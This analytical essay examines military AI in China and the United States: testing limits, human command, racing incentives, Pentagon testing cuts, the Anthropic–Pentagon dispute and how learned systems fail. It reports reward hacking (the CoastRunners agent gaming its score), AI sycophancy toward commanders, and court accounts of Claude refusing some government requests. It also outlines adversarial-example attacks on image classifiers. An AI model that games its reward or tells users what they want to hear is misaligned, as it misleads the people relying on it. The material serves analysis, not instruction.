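The scholars agree that testing is essential for trust, but several say it can't be complete because nobody can try an autonomous weapon in every scenario. For example, if ten conditions matter, such as light, rain, dust and camouflage, and each has only five settings, there are 5^10, or nearly ten million, combinations. At a hundred trials a day, testing each combination once would take 267 years. The scholars also say that trials are expensive and sometimes dangerous, and that a drone that passes alone has to be tested again as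 part of a swarm.

American testers cannot cover every scenario either, but they have records from several recent wars to help them judge which scenarios matter most. Chinese testers have to guess from exercises and other countries' wars.

### "Humans plan and AI executes"

PLA Daily is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands China's armed forces. Every article needs approval, so the articles are good evidence of what the institution is willing to say repeatedly, but they reveal little about what individual officers think.

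In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched about 57,000 of the newspaper's articles on AI, command or Party control, published between January 2018 and June 2026. The number that gave a human commander the final decision over AI, or the final responsibility for it, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles that mentioned AI at all rose from 967 to 2,513. Articles that linked AI to command roughly tripled, so those that gave a human the final decision or responsibility grew only slightly faster. Lim counted articles by keyword, which shows how often the newspaper uses a phrase but not how much weight each writer gave it.

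The reason usually given for keeping humans in command is that only a person can bear responsibility for a war, since an algorithm cannot be held to account. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (January 2025) describes an article of 31 December 2024 that added another reason. The article favoured a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", with commanders making the final decisions, partly to guard against errors that come from AI's "black-box nature".

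That formula, in which humans plan and AI executes, protects a headquarters better than it protects the people under the weapon, because a loitering munition's classifier identifies targets during execution, after the humans have finished planning. If a commander approves a plan to destroy tanks in a valley and the munition then dives on a combine harvester, the formula has still been followed. The article also claimed that even autonomous missile defences typically leave the final decision to an operator, but Patriot in automatic mode fired unless an operator intervened in time.

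Three weeks later the newspaper published a full-page article about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI on a par with human intelligence. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, Rong and Hu (2025) wrote that AGI's "inherent unpredictability and opacity" would surround commanders with a thicker "artificial intelligence fog". They expected that falling behind would lead some countries to deploy immature weapons. They also argued that an AGI weapon would deter an enemy much less if humans kept the authority to fire, but that handing over this authority would let a machine decide who lives. They did not resolve this dilemma, but insisted that AI must remain under human control.

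Both men teach at the PLA's National Defense University. Hu held the rank of major general and designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system, so in this case the author's standing is fairly clear. His influence on policy is less clear, and the article's translator found no visible follow-up to its discussion of losing control.

More recent warnings concern decision aids that staff officers could use now. In June 2026 PLA Daily called AI sycophancy a "severe threat". The term refers to a language model's tendency to give answers that match the user's opinions even when they are wrong. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the article blamed training methods and user feedback. People tend to reward answers they agree with, and a model trained on those rewards learns to agree. For example, a commander who already favours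 landing on the eastern beach may get an assessment that understates the threat from the guns behind it.

The principle that the commander decides depends on a human catching the machine's mistakes, but a sycophantic model makes mistakes that its user is unusually likely to accept. Wang and colleagues found PLA-affiliated researchers worried about other errors that people might miss. Some fear that a system will fail in ways so unlike human failures that nobody thinks to look for them. Others warn of "information cocoons", in which officers stop considering any explanation that the system has not offered.

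### The Party and its commanders

Mao's rule that the Party commands the gun is still the PLA's basic political principle. A weapon that chooses its own targets in ways nobody can foresee is outside the Party's command. An unauthorised attack is a serious failure of discipline in most armies, but in China it is also a failure of Party rule. China's arms control white paper of November 2025, quoted in *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026), calls for all relevant weapons to be "under human control to prevent unauthorized actions".

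This motive is plausible, but PLA writers rarely state it. Lim found that PLA Daily defended human command in operational terms, such as commanders and battlefields, well over twenty times as often as in terms of Party control. He cautions that the two overlap in the PLA, where an argument about professional responsibility can also serve a political purpose. Wang and colleagues found no article devoted to making military AI politically reliable, although civilian regulators have written several rules about what AI may generate. They suggest that PLA writers may take political reliability for granted.

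China's crisis strategy gives its leaders a more specific reason to want control. In *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, Bresnick (2024) describes a body of Chinese theory which holds that Beijing can manage a military crisis and gain from it. According to PLA guidance from 2013, measured escalation can help achieve political aims. That only works if Beijing can control the escalation. If Chinese drones were shadowing an American destroyer to put pressure on Washington, for example, an unplanned shot would take away Beijing's choice of when to stop. Nearly every article Bresnick read on the subject argued that AI would make escalation harder to control, though he found no sign that official guidance was about to change.

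Distrust of commanders can be an argument for AI as well as against it. The PLA's standard complaint about its own officers, the "five incapables", is that too many of them cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make an operational decision, deploy their forces or deal with the unexpected. The PLA expects human decision-makers to face still greater demands in future wars, according to *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future...* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues, 2026). A machine that assesses the battlefield and drafts orders looks like a remedy. In March 2026 three American researchers, whose article Lim discusses, argued that China's leaders do not fully trust the chain of command and may turn to AI to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

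Xi Jinping also has fewer experienced commanders to rely on than he once did. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. By August, according to Lim, only Xi and Zhang Shengmin remained of the commission's seven members. Zhang Shengmin made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field.

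But a weak officer is also less able to check a machine, because if he cannot judge a situation himself, he cannot tell when the software has misjudged it. "The commander decides" then means only that the commander presses the button. Hawley made much the same point about badly trained Patriot crews.

Fear can also corrupt the data, because officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to report good news. Suppose a brigade with a hundred armoured vehicles reports ninety as ready when only sixty can move. A planning aid that works perfectly will still propose an attack that needs eighty. The leadership knows about the false reporting, since disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Yet Lim found no mention of a connection between bad data and the purges in well over a hundred PLA Daily articles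 that discussed both AI and data integrity. He acknowledges that officers may see the connection but be unable to publish it.

The problem mostly affects software that relies on human reports, such as planning aids. It affects a classifier trained on camera pictures much less. Lim's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that AI can substitute for commanders, but it provides little evidence about the reliability of a Chinese munition.

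### What China has told the United Nations

China's diplomats have addressed the subject in a series of papers for the United Nations. In 2016 they supported a binding protocol on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, similar to the one that bans blinding lasers. A 2018 paper defined such weapons by five traits that later became the test for "unacceptable" ones. In the same month the delegation explained that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons but not their development.

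The December 2021 paper was broader, covering military AI in general. It asked governments to keep weapons under human control, with people able to halt them at any time. In 2022 China returned to the five traits. It had previously used them to define the whole subject, but now it used them to describe only the worst weapons and added a separate class of acceptable weapons that stay under human control.

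A weapon is unacceptable under this test only if it has all five traits at once, and critics say almost no real weapon does.

| Weapon | Lethal | No human at any point | Nobody can stop it | Kills regardless of target | Evolves beyond expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buried anti-personnel mine | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Tank-hunting munition, frozen weights, no abort link | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
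| The same munition, learning in flight, with an operator and an abort link | yes | no | no | no | possibly |
| Swarm that attacks anything moving, learns in the field and ignores recall | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Only the swarm falls in the forbidden class. Among existing weapons, the mine comes closest, but it is excluded because it doesn't learn. Promising to renounce the swarm gives up very little, since no sensible commander would order a weapon that could turn on his own troops. A manufacturer could also take almost any design out of the forbidden class by adding an abort button or freezing the weights.

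The charge is therefore largely right about the word "unacceptable". It is less fair to the scheme as a whole, because some weapons, like the frozen munition without an abort link, fall into neither class, and China's paper does not say how they should be treated. Beijing has not said that it treats everything outside the acceptable class as forbidden. If it did, its position would be stricter than the American directive, which prohibits no class of autonomous weapon.

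Of the five traits, evolution is the most relevant to predictability. It treats a weapon that learns to exceed human expectations as a danger in itself, whereas the American directive treats a large change in a weapon's algorithms as a reason to review it again. But the trait covers only part of the problem that Chinese scholars describe. In Bresnick's sample, Niu Yifeng and Wang Chang, writing about arms control for these weapons, say that neural networks reduce predictability, without limiting this to networks that keep learning. A munition with frozen weights can still mistake a harvester for a tank in a landscape it never saw in training, and the five traits would not cover that failure.

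Later statements have returned to general language. Yuan reports that in October 2025 the Chinese delegation told a United Nations committee that military AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable". He calls Beijing's position ambivalent, and cites analysts who think it wants to keep as much freedom as possible to develop military AI and compete with the United States. A definition that forbids only weapons nobody wants would suit that aim, but it would also suit a government that wanted a modest first agreement every state could sign. It is impossible to tell from the wording alone which of these China had in mind.

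### Whether China cares less about safety

Takagi (2025) concluded in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* that the PLA was "deeply aware" of the dangers of military AI. Some Americans have argued that China takes these dangers less seriously than the United States does, and Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, set out to test a version of this argument, that Chinese theorists overlook AI's weaknesses. He examined all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023, of which 132 dealt with the military use of AI. He found extensive discussion of weapons escaping control, biased training data, unintended first strikes and breaches of the laws of war, and concluded that the writers' points resembled those in American articles.

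In May 2026, Yuan, a political scientist at the University of Sydney, drew a similar conclusion from Chinese writing on AI and nuclear weapons. Chinese analysts still have fairly low trust in AI. They list unpredictable and unexplainable errors among its risks and want humans to stay at the centre of nuclear command. They also worry that, because AI systems are black boxes, neither China nor the United States can easily predict what the other's systems will do in a crisis, or on what basis.

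These writings are not a reliable description of what the PLA does. Bresnick notes that many of the writers he studied are outside the military and may know little about its secret programmes, and that those who do know would be unlikely to publish. He does not claim that any of them has influence. The articles on escalation are not official guidance.

Censorship makes the record harder to interpret. Authors may leave out criticism of Chinese weapons, in which case the real worries are greater than the published ones. Official newspapers may also print reassurances about human control because foreigners read them. Specialist journals seem less likely to publish articles for that purpose. An article about paper records in naval gunnery has little propaganda value, and Bresnick thinks it unlikely that authors writing for other Chinese experts would deliberately mislead them about the technology.

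The texts rule out the strong form of the American claim, that Chinese defence experts have not noticed the problem or do not mind it. They do not show whether the PLA tests its weapons as carefully as the Pentagon does. The Pentagon has published a directive that outsiders can read and criticise, but Bresnick noted in 2024 that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for AI-enabled war. Chinese complaints about standards and testing suggest that Chinese weapons could be checked less rigorously than American ones even if Chinese experts are just as worried.

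These writers do not reject the technology despite their worries. Takagi found an argument in PLA Daily that compares the difficulties of present-day warfare to horse manure in early twentieth-century London, a problem that seemed insoluble until cars replaced horses. On this view, AI will change war so much that many of today's objections will no longer matter. The scholars in Bresnick's survey were more sober, but they too appeared to favour building the new weapons, as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war. In line with this view, the PLA has been seeking to buy military AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of its requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024.

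## The view that rivalry will override caution

American and Chinese officers worry about machine-learning weapons, but both countries keep buying them. People who think rivalry will override caution expect this. They think an officer can sincerely dislike a weapon he cannot predict and still field it, because he would rather have it than face the other side's version without one.

Some who hold this view fear the outcome, but Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, recommends it. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, he predicted a long race in military AI and concluded that "speed wins". He told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend, so Hegseth was openly putting speed ahead of predictability where the two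 conflict.

### Why each side might hurry

The most basic reason for this view is that each government fears coming second. Neither can see the other's test results, so each guesses at the other's progress from budgets, parades and speeches, and a planner who guesses too low will take the blame if war comes. The guesses also reinforce each other. Probasco and colleagues studied the PLA's requests to companies for AI products and found that many set deadlines of three to six months. They recommended that Washington treat this as a further reason to reform its own purchasing and experiment faster, though they also recommended talks with China. An analyst in Beijing could likewise cite Hegseth's strategy as a reason for China to move faster.

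The need to act quickly gives an army a reason to remove people from decisions. In one request, the PLA sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. Suppose that each aircraft needs one decision a minute and that an operator takes ten seconds to look at a picture and answer. One operator can then handle six aircraft, so the force needs fourteen operators with working radio links, while a rival that automates these decisions needs no operators to make them.

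If a loitering munition needs an operator's approval to dive and the enemy jams its radio, it can either abort or attack without approval. An army whose munitions always abort can lose the use of all of them to a fairly cheap jammer. The Decoder's *The Pentagon’s new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* describes a later American strategy, for warships and Marine Corps units, which calls for language models and AI agents that keep working when communications fail. Hegseth has pointed to Ukraine as the war to learn from. The Straits Times reported estimates that drones account for about 70 per cent of Russian casualties there, though that figure covers drones of every kind and doesn't separate out any that chose their own targets.

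Testing is the easiest thing to cut because skipping a trial saves money and months immediately, while any resulting failure may come years later, under another minister, or never. Hegseth's strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, along with slow contracting and hiring. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said that such barriers "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

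### The race as a game with numbers

Suppose two governments each have a new machine-learning weapon. Each must choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to field it early or wait until testing is finished. A government that fields early while its rival waits gains 10 points. One that waits while its rival fields early loses 30, assuming governments fear falling behind more than they value being ahead. If a weapon fielded early fails badly, its owner loses 100 points. The chance of such a failure is p, and waiting is assumed to remove it. The numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter.

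- Field early while the rival waits: 10 − 100p
- Both field early: −100p
- Wait while the rival fields early: −30
- Both wait: 0

| Chance of a bad failure | Field early, rival waits | Both wait | Both field early | Wait, rival fields early | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +5 | 0 | −5 | −30 | Field early, whatever the rival does |
| 20% | −10 | 0 | −20 | −30 | Do what the rival does |
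| 40% | −30 | 0 | −40 | −30 | Wait, whatever the rival does |

If the rival waits, waiting is the better choice as long as the failure rate, p, is above 10 per cent. That threshold rises to 30 per cent if the rival fields early.

Below 10 per cent, both governments field early. In the first row, each loses 5 points on average as a result, although neither would have lost anything if both had waited. Each would gain by breaking a promise to wait, so they would need an agreement that they could check and enforce.

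Between 10 and 30 per cent, each government's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. At 20 per cent, a government does better to field the weapon early if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so. In this range, a change in expectations could be enough to start or stop a race, whether it comes from an alarming speech or from reassurance.

In this game, technical progress alone does not guarantee restraint and can leave both sides worse off. At a 40 per cent failure rate, both sides wait and lose nothing. If engineers reduce the rate to 5 per cent, both sides field the weapon early and end up slightly worse off.

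The game leaves out a lot. Real governments face the same choice repeatedly and can watch each other in between. They also don't know p. Finding it out requires testing, which a hurried government skips, and the people running a weapons programme have a strong incentive to underestimate it.

### What the PLA has asked companies to build

The best public evidence of Chinese conduct is the more than 9,000 PLA requests from 2023 and 2024 that Probasco and colleagues collected. The requests are part of what the PLA calls intelligentization, the rebuilding of its forces around AI. The study focuses on those for command, sensing and targeting. One was for a neural network that recognises targets in optical images. Others were for software to pick out camouflaged people, help missiles distinguish a target from background clutter, or improve the homing of torpedoes. The behaviour of these parts of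 a weapon comes from training, so the requests show that Chinese doubts about neural networks have not stopped the PLA from seeking them.

The short deadlines fit the view that rivalry will override caution, but most of the budgets were small, and none of the requests was for a major weapon system. Probasco and colleagues think many were trial purchases from which the PLA expected little. An army that wanted to find out cheaply which products fail would place similar orders, so the rush to order prototypes is weak evidence that the PLA will field weapons hastily.

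The study reports no requests in which buyers asked for explainability. It mentions testing, but for other products: systems that make deepfakes (fabricated video and audio), encryption methods and software for quantum computers. Some buyers set strict accuracy standards where they could measure performance. One request for security cameras specified an "erroneous capture rate" below one in ten million, and up to 97 per cent accuracy in recognising a face seen from the side. The study gives no comparable figure for a system that picks targets.

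The requests for proposals are good evidence that the PLA is experimenting quickly and widely, but they reveal very little about how carefully it checks the results, so it would be wrong to conclude from them that the PLA doesn't care. Probasco and colleagues describe themes and do not count how many requests contained a given demand. They left most robots and autonomous vehicles for later work, and they had no access to classified purchases. A request for proposals mainly describes the product, and the PLA may put its acceptance tests in the contract or run them itself.

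### What the Pentagon has done since 2025

American conduct is easier to track. The January 2026 strategy set up seven projects with monthly progress reports. One is to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and another is to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Hegseth also wanted new commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. If testers ran 100 realistic trials a day for those 30 days and saw no failures, they could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the model fails less than about once in a thousand tries, and they would have to repeat the tests for the next model.

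The strategy created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Because Directive 3000.09 is department policy, the board might be able to waive the senior reviews it requires, though the strategy does not mention the directive. The measures of success that Hegseth ordered cover speed of deployment, usage, effect on the mission and the "objectivity" of models, but none directly counts how often a system fails. Defenders of the approach could answer that it puts systems in operators' hands and collects their complaints within days, which may expose some faults sooner than a formal trial would.

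The clearest sign of changed priorities is Hegseth's order in May 2025 for deep cuts to the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose director judges whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983, after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an air defence gun, the Sergeant York, failed in tests. In the order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth blamed redundant functions for slowing the delivery of weapons to the troops.

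The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results a year later. It found that the office had gone from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and from 265 weapons programmes under its oversight to 173, according to a letter to Hegseth from members of Congress published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). That raised the number of programmes per authorised post from about two to nearly six. Only 106 of the 126 posts had been filled, so the office lost somewhat fewer people than posts (Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026).

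The remaining staff told the auditors that they now oversaw programmes they lacked the expertise to judge, and electronic warfare was one of the gaps. Electronic warfare includes jamming, which can cut a weapon's link to its operator and is one of the main reasons for letting weapons act autonomously. The office is therefore short of specialists who could judge whether a weapon behaves properly after losing that link.

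In February 2026, the office also oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 efforts using the middle tier of acquisition, a quicker Pentagon route for prototypes and urgent purchases. GAO noted a concern that the armed services might be choosing this route to avoid operational testing.

Sources disagree about how much harm the cuts do. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), they reduced the office's capacity but also streamlined some processes. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) thought second opinions might get worse without any effect on safety, because the services would still run their own tests. In t3n's *Auf die Hälfte reduziert*, Mark Cancian, a former Pentagon official who worked with the office, did not expect weapons to become ineffective, but thought some problems might go unnoticed until combat. The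 objection to relying on the services is that they want the weapons they are testing, which is why Congress made the office independent of them.

Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) points out that GAO found a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty system reaching troops. Rivalry with China may not have been the only motive for the cuts, which were also part of a general drive to shrink the government. The Department of Government Efficiency, which led that drive, took part in the review behind the cuts.

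On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to spread autonomous systems across the armed forces. *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch 'Autonomous Warfare Command' To Leverage 'Super Intelligence'* (Weeks, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants to launch it by October 2027 and needs the approval of Congress. The headline's "super intelligence" echoes Hegseth's speech, quoted in The Straits Times, in which he credited "superintelligence", along with cheap computing and commercial manufacturing, with the spread of low-cost precision weapons. He therefore seems to have meant AI that already exists. For the first year an interim effort, Project Agincourt, is to prepare for the command and move decisions and money closer to front-line units.

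According to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), the Pentagon will test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. Combat tests a weapon in the conditions where it will be used, which removes the problem of distribution shift for that war, but the weapon's first mistakes then kill people. Success in one country also doesn't show that a drone will work over the Taiwan Strait, where a combat trial would mean starting the war that both governments want to avoid.

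### The dispute with Anthropic

The January strategy also gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's contracts for AI services. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, wanted to keep barring the military from using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating a $200 million contract, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

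Anthropic argued that present AI models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon answered that a private company should not be able to constrain lawful military action. It also argued that commanders could not be sure that a model with its maker's restrictions would do a lawful task when they needed it. According to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents or intercepted messages about violence.

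Both arguments are about predictability. If Claude were the classifier in the loitering munition, Anthropic would worry that it might attack a combine harvester, while the Pentagon would worry that it might refuse to attack a tank.

Hegseth first proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its technology. Days later he declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for firms that expose military systems to sabotage. Anthropic sued on 9 March 2026. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked the designation temporarily that month and permanently on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its criticism, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She also wrote that Anthropic's technology was "no riskier to the national security than any other 'black box' artificial intelligence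 model". According to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026), the government maintained that it had acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms, not because of the company's views.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in a second case (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The court applied a different law, which covers anyone able to deny, disrupt or manipulate a system and does not require malice. The majority accepted that uncertainty about whether Claude would perform was a legitimate security concern and rejected the claim of retaliation. A dissenting judge thought the majority had read the word "manipulate" too broadly. Both rulings stood at the end of September 2026, so Lin's order blocked one designation, but the other kept Claude out of the Pentagon's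 supply chain.

The case partly supports the racing view, because Anthropic asked for a limit, saying its own product was unreliable, and the Pentagon tried to exclude the company instead of accepting the limit. This does not prove that the Pentagon planned to let Claude choose targets, since a government can object to a private veto even over things it does not intend to do. The Pentagon's distrust was also limited. The Week cites a report that the Pentagon kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran while calling the company a risk.

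### Where self-interest stops protecting people

The main reply to the racing view is that an army gains nothing by being first to field an unreliable weapon. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, argues that the Pentagon needs AI to deter and fight its enemies but lacks tools to predict how accurate and robust the algorithms will be. In her view, this threatens military effectiveness as well as compliance with the laws of war.

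The reply changes the game's results, but less than its supporters might hope. Suppose that a failed weapon gives its owner no advantage and its owner's rival no disadvantage. Fielding early against a rival who waits is then worthwhile only if 10(1 − p) is greater than 100p, which lowers the 10 per cent line to about 9. If the two weapons fail independently, the 30 per cent line falls to about 21. Restraint is the better choice over a wider range of failure rates, but a race is still possible over a considerable range.

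Militaries do slow down when a failure hurts their own people. The US Air Force did so after the Patriot losses, and Congress set up the testing office partly because American soldiers' rifles had malfunctioned. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon also said it was excluding the company partly because a model might refuse an order in the middle of an operation. Such a refusal would hurt the commander who gave the order.

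If the munition dives on the harvester, it harms the farmer, while the army loses one munition and may never learn what it hit. The army does suffer when the error becomes known, through lawsuits, lost allies and new enemies, but these consequences come late and are easy to dispute. Commanders who care about civilians or the law may still hold the weapon back, but out of conscience or legal duty rather than the self-interest that the reply relies on.

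A failure in a crisis, such as a mistaken shot at a patrol aircraft, could drag the weapon's owner into a war. Presidents and party leaders therefore have strong selfish reasons to avoid it, and Chinese strategists, who want to control each step of an escalation, have said so. But the danger is rare and falls on two whole countries, while the office that fields the weapon gets credit for delivering on time. A monthly report on deployment speed would not show a slightly higher chance of war.

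Suppose that, in the original game, only 40 of the 100 points lost in a bad failure fall on the army that owns the weapon, and the other 60 fall on civilians or on both countries in a crisis. An army that counts only its own 40 will field early at any failure rate below 25 per cent (10/40) if its rival waits, and below 75 per cent (30/40) if its rival does not. At a failure rate of 20 per cent, it will field early whatever its rival does, while an army that counted all 100 points would wait if its rival waited.

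So the two views may each be right about different failures. Self-interest should usually keep armies from using weapons that break down, fail to follow commands or shoot their own side. It is much less likely to keep them from using a weapon that works well for its owner on average but occasionally kills the wrong people, or one that makes a crisis a little harder to control.

### What would settle it

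Waivers of weapons reviews would be the most direct evidence of whether rivalry is overriding caution. If the Barrier Removal Board or the deputy secretary regularly exempted machine-learning weapons from review in peacetime, without urgent need, that would show that it is. A few waivers, each tied to a real emergency, would suggest that it isn't.

Test budgets are relatively easy to track. In the 2026 defence act, Congress told the defence secretary to request enough money for the testing office to carry out its legal duties. If the office regains jamming specialists and oversees many more than 15 of the roughly 110 fast-track projects, the 2025 cuts will look more like a temporary saving than a lasting choice of speed over testing.

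The strongest evidence against this view would be a weapon that an armed service delayed or withdrew because nobody could predict when it would fail, even though it worked well on average and a rival was building one too. The Sergeant York gun does not qualify because it failed its tests, which made it easy to give up.

Outsiders are now less likely to spot such a case. On 30 July 2026 the Pentagon removed 25 years of its testing office's unclassified annual reports from its public website. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's explanation that adversaries could use AI to piece together "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" from them. That is a reasonable fear, but Americans could also learn from the reports which weapons didn't work. The PLA's procurement requests have gone offline as well, so other researchers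 cannot search them again for demands about testing.

Congress can still question the Pentagon about weapons testing. In their August letter, Warren and her colleagues asked Hegseth 26 questions, including how the testing office decides which programmes to add to or drop from its oversight list, and how it treats fast-track and classified ones.

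## How learned systems surprise their makers

Governments' decisions to hurry or wait depend partly on how often machine-learning weapons fail badly. Researchers have documented several mechanisms that make such failures hard to find in trials, although many of the best examples involve civilian systems.

### Unfamiliar conditions

In 2021 the US Air Force tested an experimental program for recognising missiles. It had learned from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. When testers showed it several missiles from almost straight above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One report from that December, relayed the account of Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer. He called the program "confidently wrong", according to Fudzilla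 (2021), and blamed the people who had given it the wrong training data.

Simpson gave these figures in a talk, and the Air Force does not appear to have published the test. Accounts also differ on basic facts. Defense One wrote that the program looked for a surface-to-surface missile, while HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* describes a surface-to-air one. Air Force Times later wrote that the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", though Defense One had described a test. The case is good evidence that the problem exists, though it reveals little about how common it is.

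A missile has a very different outline from above, so Defense One seems to have understated the change of conditions by calling it subtle. Simpson was not surprised that accuracy fell. The worse problem was that the system's confidence did not fall too, because a weapon's written rules depend on that confidence.

The loitering munition's formula helps explain why this happens. It turned scores of 4.0, 2.0 and 0.5 into a share of 0.86 for "tank". Suppose an unfamiliar picture raises every score by half, to 6.0, 3.0 and 0.75. The share rises to 0.95, although the picture provides no better evidence of a tank. The formula does not measure how much the picture resembles the training data. *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves that networks of a very common type give shares close to one to some inputs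 that are nothing like their training data.

The munition's other safeguard, that eight pictures out of ten must agree, helps less than it seems to. Ten pictures of one harvester from one angle share the features that can mislead the network, so if it gets one wrong, it may well get all ten wrong. If each picture instead had an independent 10 per cent chance of error, at least eight errors in ten would happen only about once in 2.7 million attempts.

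Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that performance can collapse after changes that a person would expect to be irrelevant. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech and colleagues, 2018) gives a medical example. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospital systems it was trained on, and 0.815 on X-rays from a third. Networks could also identify which hospital system an X-ray came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Pneumonia was much more common at one of the two training systems than at the other, so recognising the source helped a network predict pneumonia at those two systems but not elsewhere.

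### Small changes that flip a label

An enemy can also change a picture on purpose, in ways a person would not notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that a network labelled "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. They altered every pixel so slightly that the photograph looked the same to a person, but the network then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence.

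Their method reverses training. Instead of adjusting the weights to shrink the error L, the attacker adjusts the pixels to increase it:

new pixel = old pixel + ε × sign(∂L/∂pixel)

Here ε is the size of the change, and the sign is plus or minus one. Such a small change works because a picture has so many pixels. Take a simplified network in which one layer turns 307,200 pixels into a score, using weights that average 0.01 in size. The attacker shifts each pixel by 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. If all the shifts push the score the same way, they change it by 307,200 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 12. That would be much larger than the munition's scores of 4.0 and 2.0. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.02, so ordinary camera noise would almost never reveal the weakness.

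An enemy can paint a vehicle to change how it appears to a munition's camera, even though he cannot edit the pixels inside the camera. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their network misclassified the sign in 84.8 per cent of the frames they checked. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, printed a plastic turtle with an altered pattern on its shell. A network classified it as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and as a turtle in two.

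Both teams had full access to the networks they attacked. An army would need a copy of the enemy's network or a similar one, and could, for example, recover a copy from unexploded munitions.

Engineers can defend a network against altered pictures by including such pictures in its training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) reports 74 per cent accuracy under attack on a standard set of small pictures, a record at the time. People managed only about 90 per cent on such altered pictures, so the pictures themselves account for part of the shortfall. Even so, a network that misreads a quarter of the pictures an enemy has altered is unreliable for choosing targets.

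Armies may also miss this weakness because they divide testing between separate teams. In an example from Kapusta and colleagues, a security team checks a robot's software for common vulnerabilities, while a safety board checks that its mechanical parts are reliable. Both approve the robot, but neither tests its camera with a deceptive patch.

### Scores that miss the goal

A learned system can also behave as its training encouraged and still do the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a program trained to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets repeatedly as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished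 the race, but it scored on average about 20 per cent higher than human players.

More trials would not have revealed this to testers who looked only at the score, because the score itself was wrong.

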